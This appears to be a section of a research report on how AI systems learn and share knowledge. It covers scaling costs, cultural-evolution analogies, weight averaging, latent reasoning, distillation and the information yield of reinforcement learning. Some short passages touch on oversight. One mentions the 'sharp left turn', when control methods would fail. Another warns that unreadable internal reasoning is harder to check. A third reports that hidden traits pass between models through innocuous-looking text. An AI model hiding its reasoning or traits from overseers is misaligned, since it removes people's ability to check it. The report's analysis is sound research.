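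For larger models, the answer depends on how one measures size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* applies a 2022 result, the Chinchilla scaling law, which implies that the most efficient amount of training computation grows with the square of the number of weights. A model with twice the weights does about twice as much arithmetic per token and should train on about twice as many tokens, so training it takes about four times as much computation. AI costs are therefore also quadratic in the number of weights or training tokens, but close to linear in the amount of training computation. Shah's "unit of learning" could mean any of these measures.

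Developers' spending suggests that the quadratic cost of weights is less of a handicap for AI than for brains. With a fixed budget, they generally train one large model instead of thousands of small ones that teach each other. The larger model presumably learns enough more from each token to justify the higher cost. This evidence is indirect, though, because few developers have seriously tried the alternative at scale.

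The objector also cited OpenAI's data on notable AI systems, in which the computation used for training had risen 300,000-fold while model size had risen less than 100-fold. If computation grew with the square of model size, that would account for a factor of at most 10,000, leaving a factor of at least 30 unexplained. But developers can also spend computation on training a model of the same size for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Shah didn't see how the figures were relevant to social learning, and the objector agreed that they concerned only the claim about linear scaling.

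Near-linear scaling may also have a limit. Epoch AI explains that as developers spread training over more chips, each chip multiplies smaller blocks of numbers. The multiplication time falls faster than the time needed to move numbers in and out of memory, so past some scale the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. The measurements above only go up to 12,288 chips, and a could well be higher for much larger clusters.

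### Did culture save knowledge that used to die?

Shah's other reason, that models need not die, bears on whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps. Humans split from the other apes recently by evolutionary standards, yet they have become far more successful. Some forecasters infer that evolution reached a point where small changes brought large returns, and that AI research might do the same. According to the 2019 essay, cumulative culture makes this more plausible, because brain size and social learning can each drive the other upwards. Shah agreed, but it made him only slightly more inclined to expect jumps.

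Quintin Pope argued the opposite from the same history in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods for controlling it stop working. His essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

He argues that in most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only genes reach the next generation, and natural selection changes them very slowly. Human culture ended most of that loss by letting each generation keep part of what the previous one learned.

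Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation, and that culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn. That is equivalent to about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one for natural selection.

The estimate treats a moment of learning and a generation of natural selection as steps of equal value, which nobody can check, and the fraction preserved is a guess. But the estimate leaves plenty of room for error. Even if culture preserved only one ten-millionth of what people learn, it would still make 120 updates for each one made by natural selection. A more serious problem is that most of what a generation passes on is what it received, so culture must advance much more slowly than it transmits knowledge. A child who learns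 to make a harpoon, for example, preserves the technique without improving it.

AI developers train a model and save its weights, whereas evolution discarded the results of billions of steps of learning and kept only a small change to the design of the next generation. To recreate the human jump, Pope argues, developers would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more resources than the outer process that shapes it, and then leave it unsupervised. That would be a poor plan even for a developer who cared only about capabilities. He cites a method for training systems to learn quickly, in which the inner process used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

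Developers eventually retire their models and often start the next one from random weights. Pope accepts this but points out that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If each uses four times as much, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would therefore be a modest gain, far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

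### Was lost learning the real bottleneck?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. He argued that passing on useful information is so advantageous that many ways of doing it have evolved. For example, parents teach by example, mothers influence their young through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind.

He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's cortex, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. Kulveit found it suspicious that animals had not evolved to pass on more of what they learned if they could gain so much by doing so.

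Chimpanzees copied poorly in the experiments with toddlers and the puzzle box, which weakens this objection. A brain can evidently respond to what others do without being able to reproduce it. One reader of Kulveit's reply also argued that the other channels are far weaker than speech. A dam changes young beavers' surroundings but doesn't teach them to build one, and imitation doesn't convey why a technique works. On this view, Pope was wrong to say that all learning was lost but could still say that learning didn't improve from one generation to the next without culture.

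Kulveit proposes instead that culture mattered because it was itself a search process. Ideas spread from person to person, change on the way and outlive the people who hold them, so a population can explore many possibilities at once. People found fire, symbolic language and trade this way. A greater capacity for social learning may have evolved afterwards, because by then there was more worth learning.

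He illustrates the difference by imagining a world where anyone who repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises their fitness by half. For a million years, ancestors might have more than enough memory for the string but gain nothing because nobody has found it. Once somebody stumbles on it, the benefit arrives all at once. The sudden jump comes from finding the right content, and a greater ability to transmit information would not have caused it.

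It is hard to tell which account is right by studying modern humans. Kulveit compares them to chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves because people bred them to. A chihuahua's tameness doesn't show that its wolf ancestors had a hidden capacity for it. Similarly, children's talent for copying may be a result of many generations of culture rather than what started it.

Another difficulty, raised in a comment on the original essay, is that human capabilities seem to have jumped at least twice, once when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways and again when enough of those people came together. People could already pass knowledge between generations by the second jump, so this ability cannot be the whole explanation.

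Kulveit makes a good case that nobody understands the human jump well enough to rule out a counterpart in AI. Pope needs that understanding for his strongest conclusion, that forecasters should ignore evolution altogether. But the same lack of understanding makes the human case weak evidence for a jump. Kulveit thinks that if it favors either side, it favors a jump, because cultural search found several large advantages in quick succession. The simulated species in the Cultural Brain Hypothesis give similarly limited support. They took off only under particular conditions, some of which depended on the drawbacks of large brains and on imperfect copying, whereas developers can copy a model's weights exactly.

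Pope has a stronger case for his narrower claim that developers do not discard anything like 100,000 times as much learning as they keep during training. He doesn't rule out rapid progress by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new training data faster than people can. He argues that forecasters should judge both possibilities mainly from what happens in AI development.

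His mechanism may still apply to AI systems after training. Kulveit pointed out that a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat and find that the model no longer knew it. Some newer systems save notes between conversations, but their weights normally stay the same until developers train them again. Millions of conversations are therefore like a generation of animals that learn separately and die. Developers recover some of this learning when they train on records of a model's work. Recovering the rest would help much more if users often taught the model things missing from its training data than if most conversations repeated what it already knew.

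## What is lost when AI systems share knowledge through words instead of internal states?

The 2019 argument for adding chips rested partly on developers' direct access to a network's internal representations. Words leave out a lot, because a language model reduces thousands of activations to a single choice from a list each time it writes a token. But the argument holds only if the discarded activations contain something useful that the words don't. Researchers can test this by connecting one network to another without going through text.

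### Hinton's trillion bits

The best-known case for sharing internal states is Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), which describes thousands of identical digital agents that study different datasets and then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Analog computers can't do this because each one's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware. A new analog computer would have to learn by mimicking an older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

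Geoffrey Hinton thinks brains are also limited by having to share knowledge through words. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he estimated that a sentence contains maybe 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. In a podcast excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths.

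Measurements of speech give a higher rate than Hinton's. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared recordings in 17 languages and found that all conveyed roughly 39 bits a second, because languages with less information in each syllable are spoken faster. Saying a trillion bits aloud would take about 800 years at that rate and more than 3,000 at Hinton's.

Hinton put the machines' advantage at "billions of times" in the interview, but the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* has "millions". The difference matters less than it seems to, because both figures describe how much data moves, not how much anyone learns from it.

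### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose two copies of a network both have a weight of 2.4. The first copy reads some text and computes its gradient, a list showing how a small change to each weight would affect its errors. For this weight, the gradient implies an increase of 0.1. The second copy reads different text, and its gradient implies an increase of 0.3. The training program averages the two and raises the weight to 2.6 in both copies. It does the same for every other weight, so the copies are identical again and each has learned from both texts. With N copies, the rule is

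w_new = w_old − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

where g₁ to g_N are the copies' gradients for that weight and η is the size of the step.

This works only if a given weight does the same job in every copy. Networks with different architectures may not even have the same number of weights, and sharing an architecture isn't enough. Suppose two networks with the same architecture tell cats from dogs. In one, the first unit responds to whiskers and the second to floppy ears, and in the other the units are reversed. Both networks work, but if a developer averages their weights, each unit responds half to whiskers and half to floppy ears, and the resulting network can't tell the animals apart.

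In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. They then averaged each pair's weights to make a single network. This network performed badly if the pair had started from different random weights, but better than either original if they had started from the same ones.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion article in South Korea's OhmyNews, argues that Hinton's description misleads the public. Chatbots normally keep the same weights between training runs, so the copies that serve users have no changes to share. The article also points out that one copy might need to raise a weight that another needs to lower. The first objection is right about most current products, but it concerns how developers deploy models, not what networks can do.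 The second is weaker because such conflicts occur at every step of ordinary training, and the program settles them by averaging.

### What the message is worth

A gradient depends only on the current weights and the text that the copy has just read. All the copies have the same weights, so any of them could compute the average gradient from the combined text. Suppose the copies read 4 million tokens between them before each averaging. The larger K2-Horizon models have 250,624 possible tokens, so each token takes about 18 bits to specify and the whole text fits into 72 million bits. The trillion-bit message therefore contains no more information than this text, which is about 14,000 times smaller.

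Sharing internal states saves AI systems work. If a thousand copies of a model share what they learn this way, each does a thousandth of the reading and benefits from all of it. People can't do this, because a student with an excellent reading list still has to read the books. Hinton is right that this is a large advantage, but it's an advantage in computation, and words have enough capacity to carry the underlying information.

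Developers can also greatly reduce what the copies of a model send each other during training without much harm. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues found that 99.9% of the gradient data exchanged in training was redundant, and they cut the traffic by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for 500 steps at a time before averaging. The resulting language model was as good as one whose copies had averaged after every step.

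Averaging gradients doesn't create knowledge either. The average of a thousand gradients is exactly the gradient one copy would get from reading all the text as a single batch. Hinton's thousand agents are therefore one learner with a lot of hardware, much like the large clusters whose costs rose almost linearly. They share each discovery instantly, but somebody still has to make the discovery or write it down. Because the copies are identical, they are also poor at exploring different ideas, which was an important function of a population in the models of human culture.

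### Reasoning without writing it down

Internal states might still be better than words for thinking. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative called Coconut. At each reasoning step, the model uses its last set of activations, which the researchers call a continuous thought, as the next input without first turning it into a word.

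The researchers first trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on problems with full written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. They compared several versions of the model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles that require searching through a network of made-up categories (ProsQA).

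| Method | School maths: accuracy | School maths: tokens | Logic puzzles: accuracy | Logic puzzles: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

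On the logic puzzles, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues say this is because a continuous thought can keep several options open. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest initial score, 0.33, to one branch, but a step later gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. Switching would have been harder if the model had written down its first choice.

The pause tokens cast doubt on that explanation. They did almost as well on the puzzles, even though they are blank and give the model room to compute without passing any thought from one step to the next. Most of the gain on the puzzles seems to come from the staged training. The best evidence that continuous thoughts carry something useful comes from school maths, where they beat pause tokens by 10 points, though written reasoning did better still.

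The fourth row of the table matters more for the choice between channels. Without written solutions to start from, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly. Training didn't find its own way of reasoning in the continuous space; the model learned to reason internally by first imitating reasoning in words.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) interprets results like these as a trade-off, in which internal reasoning explores well but fails "catastrophically" at exact computation. "Catastrophically" is too strong for a gap of nine points on school maths, and the pause tokens weaken the case for better exploration. A plausible reason for the loss of precision is that an internal state can be slightly off and the errors can build up, whereas a model that writes "7" starts every later step from exactly 7. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a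 related theoretical result that high certainty helps a model carry out steps precisely but discourages exploration.

Later methods stayed closer to written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one of them, CODI, which trains a model to match its internal states at certain steps to those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. Methods of this type caught up with written reasoning on GPT-2. But *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that none matched it on mathematics in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap grew with model size.

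Fan and colleagues narrowed the gap with a system called LOTUS. It sets aside a block of internal positions for each reasoning step and passes all the blocks through the network together several times. Writing out a solution takes one pass per token, while LOTUS needs only a small fixed number. During training, each position has to predict the corresponding token of a correct written solution. On a model with 3 billion weights, LOTUS scored within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and slightly higher on average on other mathematics tests. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than written reasoning in compact formulas and 6.9 times faster than written reasoning in ordinary sentences.

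LOTUS is the strongest of these results for internal reasoning, but it improved speed while accuracy stayed about the same. The training still depended on solutions in words, and researchers could recover most of the written steps from the internal positions. The model had three billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, so it's an open question whether the method would keep up at that scale, where earlier methods would have fallen well behind.

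Reasoning that nobody can read is also harder to check. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) reports that 8.8% of predictions from models reasoning internally were confident and wrong. People and models also make confident mistakes in writing, so that number alone doesn't show that internal reasoning is less reliable. But a written solution gives a reader a chance to find the faulty step. Developers may end up using both kinds of reasoning, and *The Latent Space* (2026) describes hybrid systems that search internally and write out selected steps.

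### Models that skip the conversation

When two language models work together, one normally writes a message and the other reads it. In 2023 Chau Pham and colleagues tried a small change called CIPHER, in which the sending model passed on an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. In debates between models, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points over ordinary language.

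Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets one language model pass information to another without writing text. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores numbers about every token in a cache, which the model can refer back to later. With this method, one model reads the question, and a small additional network translates its cache into a form that a second model can use. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, the second model was about three to five points more accurate than when the first sent it text, and it answered about twice as fast. Most of the receiving models were very small, with around 600 million weights.

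A gain of a few points is modest for the amount of data involved. A Qwen3 model with 600 million weights stores over 900,000 bits in its cache for every token, roughly 50,000 times the 17 or so bits needed to specify the token itself. Much of the time saved comes from the first model not having to write anything.

LatentMAS, from Jiaru Zou and colleagues, combines this approach with continuous thoughts. Each agent reasons internally and passes its cache to the next, and only the last writes an answer. On nine benchmarks, with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion weights, these agents were on average a few points more accurate than agents that exchanged text. They also produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and finished about four times faster. LatentMAS needs no extra training because its agents meet Hinton's condition, applied here to activations. They are copies of one model, so their internal states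 already match.

Different models need translators to share internal states. Ten models that all communicate through Cache-to-Cache would need up to 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair, and developers would have to retrain some whenever a model changed. Text works between any two models, including future ones, and people can read it.

In KVComm, a 2025 method, a model that has a document shares part of its cache of internal states with a model that has a question about it. Sharing the cache from as few as 30% of the layers came close to the performance of a single model given both the document and the question, which the study treated as the best possible result. So if the receiver has time to read the original text, it may gain nothing from the sender's internal states. Sharing them helps most when the alternative is a short summary, or when rereading everything would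 take too much computation.

### Can AI agents learn by watching one another?

Copies that merge their weights don't need to observe each other, but agents with different weights might. In 2021, Kamal Ndousse and colleagues tested whether RL agents learn to observe others in a simple grid world. The agents earned points by visiting several goals in the right order and lost points for mistakes, so exploring alone was risky. Experts who knew the order moved around where the agents could see them.

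Ordinary RL agents mostly ignored the experts. The agents began to learn from them only after the researchers adjusted the training environment and added an extra task, predicting what the agents would see next. These agents picked up skills that solo learners had missed, and could follow an expert in a world they had never seen. When the researchers mixed in some solo practice, the agents kept the skills when alone and did better than agents that had always trained alone.

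Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind extended this to three-dimensional worlds in a 2023 study. An agent followed a partner through coloured spheres, then had to repeat the route once the partner had gone. Although the agents trained only with scripted partners, they could later copy a human player in real time, with no change to their weights. The researchers had to give them a memory, make them attend to the partner, remove the partner at unpredictable moments and keep varying the worlds. Social learning did not emerge from general ability alone, which loosely fits Heyes's view that people have to build the skill out of simpler ones.

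In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether knowledge could build up over generations, which neither of those studies did. Their tasks required agents to remember sequences, find goals in order and plan short routes. Each new generation could watch the previous one for part of its training but also had to explore for itself. Performance kept rising over several generations, and the final agents beat agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Agents that relied too much on their predecessors could not improve on them.

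Shah's calculation implies that a single long-lived learner should do at least as well as a series of short-lived ones, because it never has to copy what it already knows. One plausible explanation is that the calculation assumes a learner that stays equally good at learning. Real networks can get stuck early on a mediocre strategy, and starting over with a good example to watch gives them another chance. This benefit of social learning doesn't depend on death or the demands of large brains. But these worlds were tiny, and a developer might get the same benefit by resetting part of the network.

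### When does a student match its teacher?

Distillation is the most common form of social learning among AI systems. The teacher's outputs can contain more than a single answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a large model that assigns a picture probabilities of 0.9 for a dog, 0.06 for a wolf and 0.02 for a fox. A student that learns to reproduce all of these also learns which animals look alike, so it learns more from each example than it would from the word "dog" alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used this technique to compress the knowledge of many models into one. Distillation doesn't require identical networks, since the student can have any architecture.

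Students can also learn well from text alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 79.8%, and a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale RL, it reached only 47.0%. The student therefore came close to its teacher's score by training on text, with about a twentieth of the weights. It had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the examples may mainly have taught it how to use what it knew.

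Knowledge that a student model lacks is much harder to pass on through words. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

Text can also pass on things that no human reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Models with the same starting weights can evidently transfer some of their internal differences through text, although no one can look up those differences by reading it.

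A student can even become more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. In Sana's podcast transcript *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton describes training a network on handwritten digits after mislabelling half of them. The network's error rate fell to 5% or less. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, half the sevens are still labelled "seven", while each wrong label appears on less than 6% of them. The network learns the most common label, which is the correct one. If the teacher labelled most sevens as ones, the student would learn that mistake instead.

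A student model can also outperform its teacher if it is more capable to begin with. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It learned which task to do from the weak labels, but much of its ability to do the task came from pretraining. The same approach worked far less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

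Developers can also improve on the teacher by choosing what the student trains on. If a teacher solves half its problems and a program checks the answers and discards the failures, the student trains only on correct solutions. DeepSeek filtered R1's solutions this way. The extra information comes from the checker, as in RL with verifiable rewards.

In 2025, Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared distillation from a teacher model with training on the original data across many model sizes. Distillation made better use of computation if a teacher was already available or would train many students, but only up to an amount of computation that grew with the student's size. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly was generally better.

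## How much can a model learn per unit of computation from human text and from its own trials?

In the DeepSeek and Qwen3 experiments, a small model gained more from a teacher's outputs than from its own RL, partly because a worked solution contains the answer, while a reward shows only whether the model's own answer was right. Information theory quantifies that difference, and the same calculation applies to text written by people.

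### Seeing the answer or getting a mark

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives the right word, "Canberra", a probability of p. In pretraining, the model sees "Canberra" and can gain −log₂ p bits, which is the usual pretraining loss with the logarithm in base 2. If p is one in eight, that is three bits.

In RL, the model guesses and a program marks the guess right or wrong. A right guess has probability p and is worth −log₂ p bits. A wrong one has probability 1 − p and is worth −log₂(1 − p) bits. On average, a mark is therefore worth at most

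H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This average peaks at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

| Pass rate p | Seeing the right answer | Success-or-failure mark, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a model needs almost 900 attempts to get as much information from pass/fail marks as from seeing the answer once. Nearly every attempt fails, and each failure provides only about 0.0014 bits because it was so likely.

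The last row compares an average with a single case, so it doesn't show that RL provides more information per example. The model gains 0.15 bits when the answer it gave a 90% probability turns out to be right. One time in ten that answer is wrong, and the model then gains at least 3.32 bits from seeing the correct one. The average gain from a demonstration is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits, the same as for a right-or-wrong mark. At every pass rate, a demonstration provides on average at least as much information as a mark, because the right answer also shows whether a guess was right. RL's advantage is that nobody needs to have written the answer down.

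An untrained model would also spend most of its time in the top rows of the table, where pass rates are lowest. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it starts with a pass rate of about one in 100,000. If each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of computation, reaching a pass rate of 10% takes four-fifths of the total.

### From bits per answer to bits per token

The table leaves out the computation needed to produce an answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, included this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He counted the information available per token, using tokens as a rough stand-in for computation.

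In pretraining, every token gives the model new information. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. Late in pretraining, the next token is fairly predictable from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits.

In RL on checkable tasks, the reward arrives only at the end of each attempt. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem and the May 2025 version used 23,000, so Ord assumes that the reward provides less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Longer tasks provide even less per token. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million of these itself, so training on such tasks would yield less than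 one bit per million tokens.

Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives pretraining an advantage by a factor of at least 30,000 on competition problems and 3 million on long tasks. As Ord stresses, both ratios compare upper limits on what a model can learn. A model may learn much less than these limits allow.

The 3-bit figure is probably the more inflated of the two. It includes unpredictable details, such as the name a novelist picked for a minor character, and learning these helps with nothing else. Ord checks the figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion weights and to have been trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At about 30 bits per weight, that makes 3 bits of storage per token. But developers can often round weights to 4 bits with little loss, which would leave only 0.4 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would have stored 4,000 times the most that RL on competition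 problems could supply per token.

RL can improve a model with very little information. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics for 200 steps, with 512 problems in each step and 16 attempts at each problem. That makes 1.6 million attempts, which supplied at most one bit each. At 3 bits a token, ordinary text contains as much information in about 550,000 tokens, or four or five novels. The attempts could have filled up to 27 billion tokens. The model still became better at mathematics, and training on four or five more novels would hardly have had that effect.

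### Why a few bits can be enough

All the bits in a reward concern the task, whereas much of the information on the web is useless for most purposes. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of bits doesn't limit how much a score can improve. Picking the best of eight finished training runs adds at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3, but a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

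Pretraining also raises the model's pass rate to the levels in the table where marks are informative. If it raises the pass rate on some kind of problem from one in a thousand to one in ten, each later attempt can yield about 41 times as much information.

GRPO, a common RL method for language models, shows this effect. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the program compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. With groups of 16, only 1.6% contain a success at a pass rate of 0.001, while about 81% contain both successes and failures at a pass rate of 0.1.

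Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, removed problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative. They left out problems on which every attempt in a group got the same mark, and permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the level of performance that training eventually reached.

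They also gave the same RL recipe to a model with 8 billion weights and to a much larger one, Llama-4 Scout. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much RL computation. The models differ in design, size and prior training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic, in which better preparation makes every trial more productive. As in the OctoThinker experiment, text and trials complement each other, so a ratio of 3 million between them doesn't justify stopping RL.

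### Learning to reason in 13 parameters

If RL delivers little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to store it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, and froze all of them. To each frozen matrix of weights W they added an adjustment:

W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ) Vᵀ

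U, S and V come from W and represent its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which set the weight of each P matrix. Many layers can share the same v, so the whole network may have only 13 adjustable numbers, or even one.

The researchers trained this model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), either by RL or by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions.

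| Numbers trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training involved three passes through about 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which makes about 90,000 attempts and at most that many bits of reward. RL's signal is sparse, but it could still have contained more than 400 times as much information as the 13 numbers can store.

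Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does worse than RL because a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. The model has to use its few trainable parameters to learn the demonstration's phrasing as well as its method. In RL, useful features correlate with high rewards, and irrelevant ones average out over many attempts.

The jump from 76% to 91% may overstate the gain. In another comparison in the same work, which takes its baseline from an earlier study, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and only 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Harder problems give better evidence. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when RL could change every weight. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight, and training 196 gave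 87%.

Twenty-six bytes is too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. These results suggest that the ability comes from text and that RL makes a small but valuable adjustment, at least in mathematics, the only subject the team tested.

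*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, had already reported that RL works as well through small add-on matrices as through changes to all the weights, as the company's researchers had expected from the information argument. But finding a good small change can require many more adjustable numbers than storing it does. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) wrote that RL often gives poor results when the model can adjust only a few numbers from the start. They first trained a teacher model without that restriction, then distilled it into a change of a few kilobytes.

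### Can developers make the signal denser?

The simplest alternative to marking each attempt right or wrong is to give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. One reward counted only exact matches with the correct answer, and two others gave credit for overlapping words. RL raised the average share of exact matches from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The exact-match reward produced the fewest exact matches in all three repetitions.

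A likely reason is that a group of 16 wrong answers provides no information under the strict reward, while partial credit still separates near misses from nonsense. The study, which covers one small model, proposes a similar mechanism but doesn't establish it. Ord doubts that partial credit can add much information. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle convey 32 bits, but he thinks a model could use only a few of them.

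Process rewards score each step of a solution. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a reward model on them. When this reward model was used to choose the best of many solutions to competition-style problems, the chosen solution was right about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The experiment did not test how well a language model learns from the reward model. DeepSeek later tried process rewards in RL and gave them up, partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct.

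In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by comparing the probability it would have given that token with the probability the student gave it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is log₂(0.05/0.5), or −3.3, so the token was probably a mistake. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that this method gives a dense signal about the student's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives a dense signal about text somebody else wrote, and RL gives a sparse signal about the student's own attempts.

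Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 result, a better score for about a tenth of RL's GPU-hours, came from this method. It also describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose student learned from more than ten specialised teachers. Thinking Machines Lab put the speed-up over ordinary RL at 50 to 100 times. None of these figures includes the computation needed to produce the teachers, though. A teacher has to learn from the sparse signal once before other models can learn the same thing from it with much less computation.

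Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger teacher. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, look at the outcome and write a few short notes on what went wrong. The model then made a new attempt without the notes, and the same model, with the notes added to its prompt, acted as teacher and scored each token of that attempt. Trained this way, a model with 8 billion weights reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO. The method also worked on longer tasks, such as those in a simulated web shop, where the trained model completed 64.7%.

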